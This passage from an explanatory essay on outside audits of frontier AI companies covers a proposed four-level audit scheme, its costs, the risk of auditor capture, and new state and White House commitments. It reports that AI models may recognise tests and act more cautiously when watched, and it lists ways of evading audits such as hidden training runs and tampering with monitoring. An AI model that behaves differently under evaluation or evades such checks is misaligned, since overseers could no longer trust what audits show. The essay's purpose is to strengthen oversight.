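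The researchers needed no help from Volkswagen, and their method avoided the laboratory's weakness because the software would not treat a long drive as a laboratory test. AI models may also recognise tests, and *Issues in Science and Technology* warns that they could learn to perform for a test without being told to. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports on an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

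The obvious equivalent of a road test would be to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to examine the model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because random samples do not help anticipate new problems. Sampling would also require the developer's permission.

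Volkswagen is therefore the best precedent for a product that behaves differently under test. But its engineers cheated deliberately to meet a fixed legal limit, measured in physical units. Soviet statistics are a better guide to claims about overall safety, where averages, definitions and missing results can mislead even when nobody set out to cheat.

### Four levels of audit

Car buyers did not have to trust Volkswagen's engineers once outsiders had tested the cars. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check AI companies in the same way, but with access to confidential information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much an audit could have detected. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

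| Level | What auditors get | What they could find | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks with one system and limited internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months with internal documents, samples of logs and staff from several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
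| 3 | Several years with full access to models, records and decisions | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous monitoring, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

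Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced companies. Both levels assume that the company is not actively trying to deceive the auditor, so they would suit a company that makes mistakes or judges itself too favorably, but not one that commits fraud. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

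In their view, METR's early review of Anthropic's sabotage report was one of the first level 1 audits. METR later worked inside the company for eleven weeks, which was closer to level 2 in length and access, but it examined only one question.

The proposal also addresses the risk that an accurate audit of one model will give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor might find that a company's main product is well protected but never see an internal version with fewer restrictions. Or the auditor might approve a model that the company then connects to new tools. A company with a strong public product might also guard its model weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those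 conditions change.

Their level 4 does the most to keep errors independent, because it requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies. At lower levels, they suggest smaller precautions. Auditors would work in a test environment that the company could not watch, so that it could not train its models on the questions. The auditors would also hide distinctive markers among the questions, which would show up later if a model had learned from them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of leaving the matter open.

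### Cost, secrecy and staff drinks

Cost is a minor obstacle for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million. The expense would be harder on smaller developers, and some might leave a voluntary system that their less careful competitors had never joined.

Qualified people may be scarcer than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot otherwise examine the work done in that role. Many people with the right skills work at AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it.

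Secrecy and security are harder problems. An auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them, and at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen. Export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material.

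Other industries have partial solutions. Before a merger, companies often let a small "clean team" study confidential records in a sealed environment and keep its members away from commercial decisions. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using monitored computers. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to test a system that lets each side keep its own material private during an evaluation. So far the system has run only on small models that are not in commercial use.

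On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

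Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive". He said a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. But he feared that auditors who had a desk at the company and went to its Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise the friends they had made there. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected political and commercial interests to determine what was redacted.

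Long contact with staff lets an auditor learn what the documents leave out, but it may also give the auditor the staff's assumptions. Two embedded auditors who shared those assumptions would be closer to one independent check than to two. Rotating auditors might reduce this problem, as might a review of their conclusions by a second team that never works on site.

### Who has agreed to be audited

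Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law's rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. But an audit of compliance is narrower than an audit of safety, because a company could faithfully follow a weak framework of its own.

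Other states are deciding who may offer AI audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes two California measures. One starts work on standards for auditors, and the other creates a state register and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June 2026, includes provisions on independent verification.

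The quickest commitment came through the White House accord, in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the same date they are to set up internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum internal standards for those controls, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the audits to finish.

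The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, or limit the audit to the risks it handles best. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

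Auditors can also lose their independence when they depend on a few large clients for their income, as the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed. Accounting rules often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, and earned equal fees from them, would get about 17 percent of its income from each. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards a system in which companies do not pay their auditors directly.
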